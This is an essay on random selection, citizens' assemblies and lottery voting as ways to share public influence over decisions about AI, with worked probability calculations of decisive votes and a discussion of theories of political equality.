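# Random selection and lottery voting as ways to share influence over AI

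## Random selection, lottery voting and the question of who decides about AI

Sortition is choosing people for a public task by lot instead of by election or appointment. In lottery voting, a related procedure, everyone casts a ballot, an official draws one at random, and that ballot decides the question. Political theorists discuss both as ways to share influence over collective decisions in populations too large for each member to have much. Some of these theorists, along with a few campaigners and public officials, now want to use random selection for decisions about artificial intelligence.

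Decisions about the most capable AI systems affect people in every country. If several billion adults each cast one equal vote on such a decision, each would be guaranteed a share of influence, but one too small to notice. A random draw would instead give each of them a small chance of a large share. Individual votes also carry little influence in national elections, though the problem is milder. Jakobi's *The Egalitarian Quality of Lottocracy* (2019) uses the example of Germany, where 61.5 million eligible voters chose 709 members of parliament, or one for roughly every 86,700 voters. Jakobi concludes that an equal vote has mostly symbolic value, and that political equality could instead mean an equal opportunity to gain influence that matters.

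### Drawing people and drawing ballots

A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected group, usually balanced to match the population, that hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations or decisions. Snohomish County, in Washington State, held one on how the county government should use AI. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends and looked at bias, accuracy, the environmental footprint of data centres and how AI might improve county services. They considered more than 50 recommendations and approved 35.

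*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), a paper on data governance, describes the rough sequence most assemblies follow. Organisers draw the members. Experts and other witnesses then brief them, and the organisers may even plan the seating so that people with different attitudes and backgrounds share a table. The members discuss what they have heard and draft recommendations, and often only those with more than 75% support go to policy-makers. What happens next varies widely, and the results are not always binding. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee considers the assembly's report and presents it to the government. Some governments set a timetable for carrying out the recommendations and have to give reasons for any they reject.

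A mini-public is any randomly selected group that deliberates. The term covers citizens' assemblies, the smaller citizens' juries, and deliberative polls, in which a larger sample answers the same questions before and after discussion. The OECD report *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* includes groups that meet for just one full day as well as much longer ones. In the report's chapter *Key trends*, Česnulaitytė reports that the average citizens' jury has 34 people, meets for four days and costs about €67,000. The few citizens' assemblies with cost data cost €1.8 million on average.

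Lottery voting is simpler. Everyone votes, and an official draws one ballot at random to decide the question. Suppose 100,000 people in a city vote on whether its schools should use AI tutors, and 60,000 say yes. Under majority rule the answer is yes. Under lottery voting there is a 60% chance that the answer is yes and a 40% chance that it is no. Social choice theorists, who study voting rules mathematically, call this rule random dictatorship. The name is misleading, because the person whose ballot is drawn decides only one question. Jakobi credits the political version of the proposal to the philosopher Ben Saunders, writing in 2010.

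The practical difference between the two procedures is when the draw happens. An assembly's organisers draw names first, and only the people they draw go on to study the question. In lottery voting, everybody makes up their mind and votes before the draw. An assembly can also write its own answer, while lottery voting requires somebody to settle the options before the voting starts. Jakobi also mentions a mixture of the two, a proposal by Claudio López-Guerra to distribute the right to vote itself by lot.

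Lottocracy is a system in which randomly selected citizens replace elected legislators. In the best-known design, by the philosopher Alexander Guerrero, they would serve paid three-year terms. Most proposals about AI are far more modest and would keep elected parliaments.

### From Athens to the citizens' assembly

Athens, the usual precedent, filled most of its public offices by lot. Officials served for a year, and Jakobi writes that turnover was quick enough for almost every citizen to hold office at least once. But the draw excluded women and slaves and, according to Jakobi, people from the lower and working classes. Aristotle nonetheless considered selection by lot democratic and elections oligarchic. Jakobi agrees, arguing that elections favour a preselected few.

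The trial jury is the best-known form of random selection in countries such as Britain and the United States. A court summons residents at random, the judge or the lawyers remove some of them, and the rest hear both sides and reach a verdict. Citizens' assemblies resemble juries in most of these respects, but their recommendations, unlike a jury's verdict, usually have no legal force.

Public authorities began selecting citizens by lot to consider policy questions in the late twentieth century. Among the kinds of mini-public they used, Česnulaitytė traces the planning cell to Germany, the consensus conference to Denmark and the citizens' assembly to Canada. The number of these processes first surged between 1996 and 2000, in Germany and Denmark, and has risen again since 2011. The OECD has tracked 716 of them in 28 of its member countries between 1979 and 2023, involving more than 80,000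 randomly selected people. The busiest year was 2021, with 62. The OECD's *Innovative public participation* reports that the number of institutionalised cases, which recur under a standing mandate, rose from 22 in 2020 to 41 in 2023.

These totals are probably too low. *2025 review* (2026), a summary of a report by researchers at the University of Wuppertal and the association Mehr Demokratie, puts the German total alone at over 400, with 58 launched or completed in 2025. Either the OECD misses many cases or the German researchers count more generously. By either count, governments now use mini-publics routinely.

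The best-known cases are national, but they are not typical. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) cites the Irish assemblies of 2012 and 2016, whose work on same-sex marriage and abortion led to successful referendums, and the French conventions on climate and end-of-life care. Of the 148 processes that the OECD recorded between 2021 and 2023, 70% were local or regional, and only 3% of the 282 that Česnulaitytė analysed up to 2019 were international. Technology was a common subject between about 1995 and 2005 but became less common afterwards. Anyone who wants a randomly selected body to deal with AI worldwide can therefore draw on plenty of experience with town planning and health services, but very little at a global scale.

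### Who decides about frontier AI in late 2026

A few company leaders and governments make the main decisions about frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time. On 29 September 2026, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation. The companies accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. The accord also refers vaguely to future laws, which leaves room for stricter regulation.

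The American government still has ways to influence AI companies. In the opinion piece *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) recounts that Trump threatened the companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development, and that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, opened an investigation into harms to consumers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate testing before release and the reporting of incidents. They modelled it on the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that, unlike the brokers' organisation, the new body will have no government agency supervising it.

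*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay by Landemore (2026) with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, names Washington and Beijing as the two governments best able to shape the AI race and argues that each has strong reasons not to slow down first. The essay also points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, but that these evaluators would judge the companies against risk thresholds the companies define themselves.

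Kitson (2026), in *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way*, reports a harsher description from Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. Türk said in November that a select few govern AI with virtually no checks, participation or accountability, citing the fact that five companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity. "Virtually no checks" seems too strong, given an open federal investigation and a president willing to threaten prosecution. The complaint about participation is harder to rebut, because American officials answer to American voters, who are a few per cent of the people affected, and company executives answer to boards and shareholders.

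Even those American voters do not seem to be getting what they ask for. Austin cites polls in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction until safeguards are in place, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. These polls are decent evidence of a gap between the public and the people in charge, but weaker evidence of what an assembly would recommend, because respondents answer on the spot, without hearing from anyone who disagrees or learning about the downsides of a pause. The OECD similarly distinguishes the public judgement that deliberative processes produce from public opinion.

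### What a randomly selected body could decide

DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, argues that questions about AI are political and social as well as technical, and that company owners, experts and politicians cannot answer them alone. This claim is plausible for some decisions but much less so for others, such as choosing a chip design. Proposals for randomly selected bodies mostly concern four kinds of decision.

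**Values and acceptable risk.** Engineers can estimate how likely a system is to cause some harm, but how much harm to accept in return for the benefits is a value judgment, and executives currently decide much of this. Austin quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Altman may be right, but the people who would be harmed did not decide how much harm was acceptable. Türk made the same point by asking who decides what chances we take.

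**Rules for deployment.** These rules cover what people and organisations may do with AI systems once they exist. Snohomish County's assembly dealt with such rules for a single local government. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) uses rules on AI persuasion as its running example, and in 2023 OpenAI offered grants for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow. Deployment rules are the easiest of the four to hand over in small pieces, because a county or ministry often already has the authority to carry out what an assembly recommends.

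Landemore and Tang would let a citizens' assembly drawn from all of humanity decide how fast AI should be developed. Carrying out its decision would require cooperation between rival companies and between rival governments, which makes this the hardest of the four questions to act on.

Developers train their models to follow principles about how to behave, such as when to refuse a request. Türk suggested using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for this purpose. A single company could adopt principles written by an assembly without waiting for its competitors or a new law. Lottery voting suits this task poorly because someone would first have to write the rival sets of principles for the ballot. It works better for yes-or-no questions, such as whether to permit a particular use.

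Each kind of decision also raises the question of how much power the randomly selected people receive. *Democratic AI is Possible* proposes the Democracy Levels Framework to measure this. The framework starts from a "unilateral authority", an entity that can make decisions within some area without meaningful checks, and measures how much of that power has passed to a democratic process. This matters because random selection is meant to replace each person's tiny share of influence with a chance of a large one. If a company convenes an assembly and then ignores it, the people selected have hardly more influence than everyone else.

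### Competence, capture and legitimacy

Any such body faces three tests before it can reasonably take on decisions of this weight.

Randomly selected people are competent to decide a question if they can reach sound judgements on it when given time and good information. Members of an assembly at least get a briefing. Lottery voting has no such stage, and a single ballot drawn at random decides the result. The quality of the decision therefore depends on one voter, who may have given the question very little thought or a great deal.

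Capture is control of a public body's decisions by an interested party, through the body's agenda, information, staff or members. Random selection makes it hard to plant allies among the members, who also need no campaign money. But it does not protect against influence from whoever writes the question or picks the experts. Guerrero's design for a lottocracy includes one procedure for establishing who counts as an expert and another for choosing which of them speak. The risk of capture through experts is acute in AI because many of the people who understand frontier systems best work for the companies that build them.

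Legitimacy is a body's right to have its decisions accepted. Perceived legitimacy is whether people do accept them, which surveys can measure. A body can have either without the other. Elected governments can point out that every citizen had a vote. After a random draw, nearly everyone affected by the decision has had no part in it except a chance of being selected. An assembly of a few hundred people that ruled on frontier AI would have to justify itself to several billion people in that position.

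## A small certain share compared with an equal chance of a large one

A voter who swaps an equal vote for an equal chance of a seat loses nothing by the simplest measure. In Jakobi's German example, 61.5 million voters share 709 seats in parliament, so each voter's share is 1/86,700 of a seat, or about 0.0012%. If officials filled the seats by lot instead, the same division would give each voter a 1 in 86,700 chance of a whole seat.

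A person's expected influence is the amount of influence they might get multiplied by their chance of getting it. In the German example, it is 1/86,700 of a seat either way. But this is an average over many draws, and nobody lives through very many. Guerrero's design would replace a third of the members each year, so Germany would draw about 236 new ones. Over 60 years of adult life, a German would have roughly a 1 in 4,300 chance of serving. Jakobi concedes that the chance is "pretty small", but considers it fairer than an equal vote, partly because money and connections would no longer decide who gets into parliament.

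The odds are much worse for a world assembly. Chamie (2026), in *Changing Age Distributions of Populations*, puts the world's population at about 8.3 billion, of whom 29% are under 18. That leaves 5.9 billion adults. If the assembly had 1,000 seats, each adult would have a 1 in 5.9 million chance of being chosen. If a new assembly met every year for 60 years, and the population stayed the same, the lifetime chance would be about 1 in 98,000.

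For every adult to have a 50% chance of serving at some point in those 60 years, the yearly chance *p* has to satisfy (1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = ½, which makes *p* about 1.15%. Organisers would need to draw about 68 million people a year, enough for 68,000 assemblies of 1,000. At an average of €1.8 million each, these would cost over €120 billion a year, before any extra spending on interpreters and long-distance travel. A thousand assemblies a year is easier to imagine, but would give each adult a lifetime chance of only about 1%. So world assemblies could not do what Athens did for its citizens and give nearly everyone a turn.

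### The chance of casting the deciding vote

A share of a seat is hard to interpret, since nobody can cast 1/86,700 of a vote in parliament. For yes-or-no questions, a more exact measure is the chance that a vote is decisive, meaning that changing it would change the outcome. This chance can be compared across a vote of everyone, a vote in a randomly selected assembly, and lottery voting.

Lottery voting is the easy case. With *N* voters, each ballot has a 1 in *N* chance of being decisive, however everybody else votes.

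In a mass vote, by contrast, the chance depends entirely on how everybody else votes, so the calculation needs an assumption. Suppose that nobody has any idea how popular the proposal is, so that every level of support from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Suppose also that, once the level of support is fixed, people vote independently of one another. The mathematician Grimmett (2018), in *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems*, works out this case. Let the number of voters be odd, *N* = 2*r* + 1. One person's vote is decisive only if the other 2*r* voters split evenly, *r* against *r*. If the level of support is *u*, the chance of an even split is the expression inside the integral below, and integrating averages it over all levels of support:

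$$\int_0^1 \binom{2r}{r} u^r (1-u)^r \, du = \binom{2r}{r} \cdot \frac{r!\, r!}{(2r+1)!} = \frac{1}{2r+1} = \frac{1}{N}$$

An example with five voters gives the same answer without calculus. Four of the voters can cast from zero to four yes votes in total, and under this assumption all five totals are equally likely. The fifth vote is decisive only if the other four split two-two, so the chance is 1 in 5.

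Suppose that organisers draw an assembly of *k* people and let them vote. Each person has a *k*/*N* chance of a seat and, once seated, a 1/*k* chance of casting the decisive vote, by the same reasoning as before. Their overall chance of being decisive is therefore 1/*N*, whatever the size of the assembly. This includes lottery voting, which is in effect an assembly of one, and a mass vote, which is an assembly of everybody. The result also holds if the assembly needs 75% support to pass a recommendation, since exactly one of the equally likely totals still leaves the proposal a single vote short.

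Under this assumption, a draw changes how influence is spread but not its expected amount. All three procedures average one decisive voter per decision. Lottery voting produces exactly one every time. In an assembly of 1,001 people, about one decision in 500 is settled by a single vote, which makes all 501 members on the winning side decisive; otherwise nobody is. In a vote of 5.9 billion adults, about half of them are decisive roughly once in every three billion decisions, and nobody is the rest of the time. The "certain share" in a mass vote is therefore less certain than it sounds, because everyone is guaranteed a ballot but that ballot almost never changes the outcome.

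Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, points out that lottery voting gives voters equal chances of casting the decisive vote but not of getting their way, because a popular option is more likely to win. If every level of support is again equally likely, Grimmett's formulas imply that a person ends up on the winning side of a large majority vote 75% of the time. Under lottery voting, with the same assumption, a person agrees with the drawn ballot only two-thirds of the time. Majority rule therefore pleases more people on average, even though each person's chance of being decisive is the same under both systems.

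### When the vote is close or predictable

The three procedures differ in how much influence they give each person once the assumption about other voters changes. *Freedom and Voting Power*, by the economist Sher (2018), compares majority voting with random dictatorship (the rule behind lottery voting), assuming that each vote is an independent flip of a fair coin. Under this assumption large votes are extremely close, so each person is decisive far more often, with a chance of about √(2/π*N*). For 5.9 billion voters that is 1 in 96,000. Sher treats control over a decision as a scarce resource and concludes that random dictatorship allocates it inefficiently, because majority voting would give every voter more of it. When votes are coin flips, no other standard rule for yes-or-no votes gives voters more control on average than majority voting.

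A tie is less likely when one side is sure to win easily, even if nobody knows which side it will be. In one of Grimmett's examples, support for one side is either one-third or two-thirds, with equal probability, and the chance of a tie shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. The table applies all three assumptions to a world of 5.9 billion adults.

| Assumption about other votes | Vote of all adults | Assembly of 1,001 | Lottery voting |
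|---|---|---|---|
| Every level of support equally likely | 1 in 5.9 billion | 1 in 5.9 billion | 1 in 5.9 billion |
| Each vote a fair coin flip | 1 in 96,000 | 1 in 234 million | 1 in 5.9 billion |
| Support either one-third or two-thirds | effectively zero (1 in 10 to the power of 150 million) | effectively zero (1 in 10³⁴) | 1 in 5.9 billion |

The coin-flip row deserves very little weight. If 5.9 billion people voted by flipping coins, the result would nearly always fall within 0.002 percentage points of an even split, and no real electorate behaves like that. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-flip model on American and European elections and rejected it because it predicts far too many close results in large electorates. In the data, the chance of a decisive vote was roughly proportional to 1/*N*, as in the first row. Sher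 accepts that the coin-flip conditions never hold in practice, noting that people in the same social network or watching the same television station are likely to vote alike, and uses them as a benchmark for comparing rules. That is reasonable in a theory paper, but it makes the inefficiency of random dictatorship a weak argument against using it for a real decision.

The last row is also too extreme for most real votes, because it assumes that everyone knows the winning margin in advance. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Casting the Decisive Vote* (2023), discusses Jason Brennan's calculation that the chance of a decisive vote in an American presidential election is about 1 in 10^2,659. Brennan assumed that every voter had the same fixed probability, about 50.5%, of choosing one candidate. With that many voters, even this small lean makes a tie practically impossible. Ord replies that events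 this model rules out for the lifetime of the universe have already happened. Control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria came down to a single vote in 1985, in an election with about 2.5 million voters.

Ord's own method needs only the number of voters, the underdog's chance of winning, and the assumption that the forecast of the vote share has a single peak. At least one side of the 50–50 split doesn't contain the peak, so on that side the probabilities never fall as results get closer to a tie. That side has a total probability at least as large as the underdog's chance of winning, spread over about *N*/2 possible results. A tie is least likely if that probability is spread evenly, so the chance of a decisive vote is at least 2 × (the underdog's chance) ÷ *N*. That is 1/*N* in an even contest, a fifth of that if the underdog has a 10% chance, and a fiftieth if the underdog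 has a 1% chance.

These figures are lower bounds. The true chance can be higher, but when the result is a foregone conclusion, both the bound and the true chance fall almost to zero. The statistician Andrew Gelman uses California as an example in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024). Californians cast 15 to 20 million votes in a presidential election, but one party is so dominant there that the chance of a tie is far below 1 in 20 million. In contested states the odds are better than 1 in *N*. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2012) used polls from the week before the 2008 presidential election and estimated that a voter in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire or Colorado had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the national result. Ord cites their figure for the average American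 voter, 1 in 60 million.

For AI, the advantage of lottery voting over a mass vote depends on how evenly the question divides people. If the world voted on something that divided it fairly evenly, such as a pause in development, both methods would give each person a similar chance of being decisive. On a question with a lopsided answer, such as whether independent safety standards should exist (86% of Americans say yes in the polls Austin cites), lottery voting would give each person a greater chance, possibly many times greater. People in a persistent minority gain most, because their votes never change the result under majority rule. In Saunders's example, five of nine voters always vote together, which leaves the other four with no influence. Under lottery voting, each of the four would have a 1 in 9 chance of deciding.

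These figures cover only votes, so they probably understate the influence of assembly members. Members talk before they vote, so their votes are, by design, not independent. A persuasive member can win over dozens of others, suggest a new option or get a recommendation reworded. Few people could do any of this in an electorate of 5.9 billion. This extra influence is hard to quantify, and articulate members would have more of it than shy ones.

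### When to prefer the certain share

If a small certain share of influence and a chance of a large share have the same expected size, which one someone should prefer depends on how much they value different amounts of influence.

A voter who cares only about the decision's effect on everyone, and who is right about which option is better, has no reason to care how influence is spread. Ord observes that the total benefit of a good decision grows with the number of people affected, while the chance of casting a decisive vote shrinks at about the same rate. Suppose the better AI policy is worth €50 to the average adult, or €295 billion in total. A 1 in 5.9 billion chance of securing that policy is worth €50 in expectation, whether the chance comes from a mass vote or from a draw.

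Other people value the first bit of influence more than later bits, as most people do with money. Suppose someone can choose between a guaranteed tenth of the control over a decision and a 10% chance of full control. If the value of influence rises with its square root, and full control is worth 1, the guaranteed tenth is worth 0.32 and the gamble 0.10. Political influence can work like this when people mainly want recognition as members of the community, or assurance that nobody can ignore them completely. If the value of an equal vote is mostly symbolic, as Jakobi thinks, a ballot provides nearly all of that value even when it has almost no effect on the result, so someone who wants the symbolic value should prefer a ballot to a small chance of deciding the outcome.

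The preference flips if influence is worthless below some threshold. If anything less than half the say achieves nothing in the same choice, the guaranteed tenth is worth zero, while the gamble is still worth 0.10. A member of an assembly can do some things that a voter can't do at all, such as questioning an expert witness or getting a clause about their own language into the recommendations. Somebody who wants to do those things is better off taking the gamble.

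The time it takes to become informed also favors an equal chance of a large share, at least for assemblies. Suppose a person needs 40 hours to understand a question about AI well enough to judge it. If all 5.9 billion adults did this, they would spend 236 billion hours on one decision, and hardly any of them would affect the result. An assembly of 1,001 would need about 40,000 hours, because only its members would have to study the question. Lottery voting would not save any of this time, because every voter would have to prepare in case their ballot was drawn.

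At the scale of the world, the threshold and the effort of becoming informed seem to matter more, since 1/5.9 billion of a decision is below any threshold a person might plausibly have. But a purely self-interested person shouldn't be excited about the draw either, because a 1 in 98,000 lifetime chance of a seat is also close to nothing, and nearly everyone would end up with no influence. Any benefit of concentrating influence in a few people would mostly reach everyone else through better decisions, if the decisions are better.

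### Donor lotteries

Some charitable donors have already made this trade with money. In a donor lottery, several people pay into a common pot, and one of them is drawn to decide how to spend all of it. Each person's chance of being drawn is proportional to their contribution. According to *Donor lotteries* (2023), an entry on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money), Carl Shulman first described the arrangement explicitly in 2016, and he and Paul Christiano ran the first lottery in early 2017. Many more have followed, and by 2023 the organisation Giving What We Can was running them.

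Suppose that 100 people each pay £1,000 into a lottery, and the winner decides where all the money goes. Each of them gives up certain control of £1,000 for a 1% chance of directing £100,000, so the expected amount is still £1,000. The reasons to join are the same ones that favour a chance of a seat. Spending a week comparing charities makes little sense before giving away £1,000, but it may well make sense for £100,000, and only the winner has to do it. Some projects also can't start without a large grant. The reasons to prefer a certain share carry over too. A donor who wants to support a small local charity that needs £1,000 this year should just give it the money, because the charity would have much less use for the other £99,000.

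The analogy is imperfect because a donor lottery can't create or destroy money, while a draw among voters preserves the expected amount of political influence only under particular assumptions about how people vote. Lottery voting always has one decisive voter. A majority vote of the world's adults would have about 61,000 on average if votes were coin flips, and almost none if the result were predictable.

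Consent matters more. Donors choose how much of their own money to risk and can stay out if they distrust the other entrants. A donor who loses has lost only the use of £1,000. In a political draw, people have to live under the winner's decision even if they refused to enter. Jakobi quotes the political theorist Charles Beitz, who defines power as the capacity to get what one wants "despite resistance". The winner of a donor lottery seldom meets resistance, because charities are usually glad of the money. An assembly that limited AI development would override people who wanted it to go faster, and one that allowed it would expose people to risks that they had voted, or would have voted, against. A person's attitude to risk can justify gambling with their own share of influence, but not giving a stranger power over people who never agreed to the gamble.

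## Whether an equal chance counts as political equality

Every eligible person has the same chance of a seat in a citizens' assembly before the draw, but afterwards only the few dozen or few hundred people selected have a say in the decision. Supporters of random selection emphasise the equal chance, and even sceptics such as Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, grant that sortition promises a much more egalitarian political process. Critics point to the inequality after the draw. Both descriptions are accurate, so the two sides disagree about what political equality should equalise.

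### Impact, influence and officials

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* (1990), restated two distinctions from an article he wrote in 1987. One is between impact and influence. He defines a person's impact as the difference they can make alone, by voting or choosing. Their influence also includes the difference they make by persuading others to vote or choose as they do. Two citizens with one vote each have equal impact, but they clearly don't have equal influence if one owns a newspaper and the government censors the other.

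The other distinction is between horizontal equality, which compares private citizens' power with one another's, and vertical equality, which compares their power with that of officials. Even a dictatorship can easily achieve horizontal equality, because its private citizens are equally powerless. Vertical equality of impact is impossible in any representative government. In the United States, for example, every adult could not have as much power over national affairs as a junior member of Congress.

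Vertical equality of influence is at least roughly possible. Dworkin imagines a senator who always votes as most constituents wish, because elections are frequent and voters can easily recall anyone who does otherwise. The senator's own opinion about taxes then affects the vote no more than any constituent's opinion does.

An assembly member chosen by lot is almost the opposite of this senator. Nobody can vote the member out, and organisers want members to make up their own minds. In Dworkin's terms, the draw gives everyone an equal chance of a large impact, because each seat comes with a vote. It also gives everyone an equal chance of an audience to persuade. But after the draw, members have far more impact and far more opportunity to persuade than other citizens do.

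### The argument for an equal chance

Jakobi uses Dworkin's terms to argue that an equal chance of a seat is a better kind of political equality than an equal vote. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A political system should treat citizens as equals.
2. An equal vote has so little effect on who governs that its value is mostly symbolic.
3. Not everyone can have a substantial effect on political decisions.
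4. Elections give most of that substantial power to people with money, education and connections.
5. A lottery would give everyone an equal chance of it.
6. So an equal chance of substantial power satisfies political equality better than a guaranteed but tiny share.

It is hard to dispute that only a few people in a country of millions can have a substantial effect. There is also decent evidence that elections favour the privileged. According to figures Jakobi cites, 91% of the members of a recent German parliament were university graduates, compared with under 15% of the population. Constituency candidates for the two largest parties also spent an average of €6,600 to €10,500 of their own money on their campaigns. But Jakobi admits that it is somewhat unfair to compare real elections with an idealised lottery. Germany could reduce the financial barrier by publicly funding campaigns.

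The claim about symbolic value is weaker. The small influence of a single vote is no reason by itself to prefer a lottery, because a tiny chance of a seat can carry the same expected influence. Votes also add up, so a large enough group of German voters can remove a government even though one voter can't. People who aren't selected in a lottery have no comparable power over the members, no matter how many of them agree or how strongly.

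Even if every premise is true, the argument supports only giving people a chance of a seat. Removing their vote would need a further argument, because a country could offer both.

Dworkin rejected the aim of equalising political power, although Jakobi also describes him as wanting to do so. His example is a Rockefeller, whose fortune buys enormous influence. Someone might object to the unequal influence itself, or only to the unjust distribution of wealth behind it. To separate these objections, Dworkin imagines a society where wealth is fairly distributed but some citizens still have more influence because they have studied the issues or because others admire how they have lived. He sees nothing wrong with that. He thinks citizens who held back good arguments to avoid having too much influence would be treating politics as a contest over shares of power, when they should care about reaching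 the right decision.

This doesn't refute Jakobi, who can use Dworkin's terms without accepting his conclusion. But it shows a drawback of lotteries, which remove the advantage of a doctor whom half the town trusts as well as that of a rich donor. Someone who objects only to the donor's advantage would do better to start with limits on political spending.

Dworkin was also sceptical of using chance in modern politics. Waldron, in *A Majority in the Lifeboat* (2010), quotes him as saying that leaving decisions to chance may have worked for the Athenians for a time, but "would not work for us". This objection is reasonable when applied to rolling dice, but much weaker against an assembly whose members are chosen by chance and then make the decisions themselves.

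### Equal opportunity to hold office

Abizadeh (2020), in *Representation, Bicameralism, Political Equality, and Sortition*, argues that elections run counter to political equality. His case concerns citizens as possible office-holders, so it doesn't depend on how little one vote achieves. Voters in a free election can choose for any reason, including a candidate's looks, fame, race or sex, without answering to anyone. Somebody who would make a good legislator can therefore lose for reasons unrelated to the job. Better campaign rules wouldn't fully solve this, because only controlling how people vote would. A lottery gives everyone the same opportunity to hold office, whatever the voters' prejudices.

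Abizadeh nonetheless wants to keep elections, because they let people act together politically and hold their representatives to account, and sortition does neither. He proposes a parliament with one elected chamber and one chosen by lot, which in Canada would be the Senate. Canadians would keep their votes and gain a chance of a seat, so his proposal avoids the gap in Jakobi's argument.

In *La démocratie et la sélection*, the political philosopher Annabelle Lever replies that democracy requires an equal right to govern but not an equal chance of being selected. She compares equal chances to a rule for sharing out manna from heaven, which nobody deserves and everyone may need. Political offices are different because people create them for particular purposes, and experience, aptitude or willingness to serve may matter for those purposes.

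Lever tests the idea on trial juries, the most widely accepted use of random selection. Officials in England and Wales draw jurors from the electoral register, and people can drop off it when they move house. This has long caused concern because ethnic minorities may move more often, which would leave too few of them on juries. If equal chances mattered in themselves, the concern would extend to everyone who moves. Lever would even accept a weighted draw that gave members of visible minorities a better-than-equal chance of selection. She thinks jurors should be drawn at random in order to treat defendants and victims fairly, which doesn't require every potential juror to have the same chance.

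The argument is convincing about juries, but a seat in a legislature is valuable to its holder in a way that jury duty usually isn't. An equal right to govern also means little to someone with no realistic prospect of using it. How often that happens because of voters' prejudices is an empirical question. Where people mostly vote for parties, a candidate's looks will rarely decide the result, though parties can also be prejudiced when choosing candidates. So Lever seems right that democracy doesn't need exactly equal chances, but extremely unequal ones are still a defect, and elections often produce them.

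### Fair chances and fair results

Whether a perfectly fair draw makes up for the inequality that follows depends partly on an older dispute about whether fair chances matter in themselves.

The economist Peter Diamond gave the standard example in 1967. Two people have equally good claims to something that only one of them can have. We could give it to the first person, or we could flip a coin. Either way, one person gets it and the other gets nothing, so the two options are equally good under any theory in which only the amounts people end up with matter, and not who gets them. Diamond thought the coin flip was clearly better because it gives the second person a fair chance, and most people would probably agree.

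The philosopher John Broome argued in a 1990 essay that fairness requires satisfying equal claims equally. When a good can't be divided, the only way to do this fully is to give it to no one, which is wasteful. A lottery at least gives each claimant an equal chance, which Broome regards as a partial substitute for getting the good. Some unfairness remains after the draw because the loser's claim is still unsatisfied.

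An American judge reasoned similarly in an 1842 case that Waldron recounts. Sailors had thrown fourteen passengers out of an overcrowded lifeboat without drawing lots. The judge said that any sailors the boat didn't need should have gone overboard before the passengers, but that among people with equal rights, drawing lots was the fairest way to choose.

In all these cases, the good cannot be divided. Stone says in *Equality, Democracy, and the Right to Vote* that random selection is the right way to distribute a good when everyone has an equal claim to it and there isn't enough for everyone. He concludes that sortition and voting under universal suffrage both respect political equality "in a sense". Sortition gives a few people real responsibilities, while voting gives everybody a capacity that is worth much less.

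Power over a decision, unlike a place in a lifeboat, can be split by giving everyone a vote. If Broome is right that a chance is only a substitute for a share, splitting the power equally should come first. Someone who prefers the lottery has to argue that people have a claim to a larger role, which only a small group can have. This seems plausible for drafting a proposal, but not for a final yes-or-no decision, which millions of people can share. Equality therefore seems to favour letting an assembly write a proposal and then putting it to a referendum, as Ireland did with same-sex marriage and abortion.

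Everyone could also have a part by voting on whether to use random selection. Waldron imagines passengers in a lifeboat who disagree about whether to draw lots or to sacrifice whoever is least likely to survive anyway. A majority vote is a reasonable way to pick the method, though it would be a terrible way to pick the victim, because the least popular person would drown. A population could likewise vote on whether to hand a question to a randomly selected body, and could keep the power to end the arrangement. People who were not drawn would still have had a say in the rule that excluded them.

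### The coin-flip objection

A government that settled every question by flipping a coin would give everyone equal power over the result, both before and after the flip, because nobody would have any. The philosopher David Estlund uses this case to argue against defining or defending democracy purely in terms of equality. Umbers (2017), in *The Institutions of Democracy*, notes that coin tosses create no social hierarchy and express no contempt for anyone, yet hardly anybody considers them as good as democracy. Shoemaker (2024), in *Democratic Equality and the Elected Avatars of the People*, responds with a two-part definition, under which citizens must be equals and must together determine what happens.

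The procedures differ a lot in how closely their results follow public opinion. Suppose that 60% of the public supports a proposal:

| Procedure | Chance that the proposal passes |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50% |
| Lottery voting | 60% |
| Randomly drawn assembly of 1,001, voting without discussion | over 99.9999999% |
| Majority vote of everyone | 100% |

Lottery voting is therefore more responsive than a coin flip, especially when opinion is lopsided. A proposal with 95% support would pass 95% of the time under lottery voting, but only half the time with a coin flip. A large assembly matches the majority almost perfectly, at least if everyone who is drawn agrees to serve.

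But an assembly can match the majority without being under its control, as could a dictator who always followed the opinion polls. Deliberation may also lead assembly members to a view that most of the public rejects. Estlund's coin is therefore a weak objection to assemblies that advise, because the public or its representatives can reject the recommendations, but a more serious one to assemblies that make the final decision.

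### Whether assembly members outrank other citizens

Shoemaker thinks that the people in an assembly would be less superior to their fellow citizens than elected politicians are. He describes a 2017 meeting where Tom Reed, a Republican congressman, faced constituents who were angry at him for trying to repeal the Affordable Care Act. One cited a poll in which only 17% of Reed's constituents agreed with him. Reed answered that he was acting for the good of his constituents as a whole. Shoemaker thinks every elected representative can say this. In his view, each one stands in for an entire constituency and so counts for more than any other citizen, which is why lobbyists and journalists give them so much attention.

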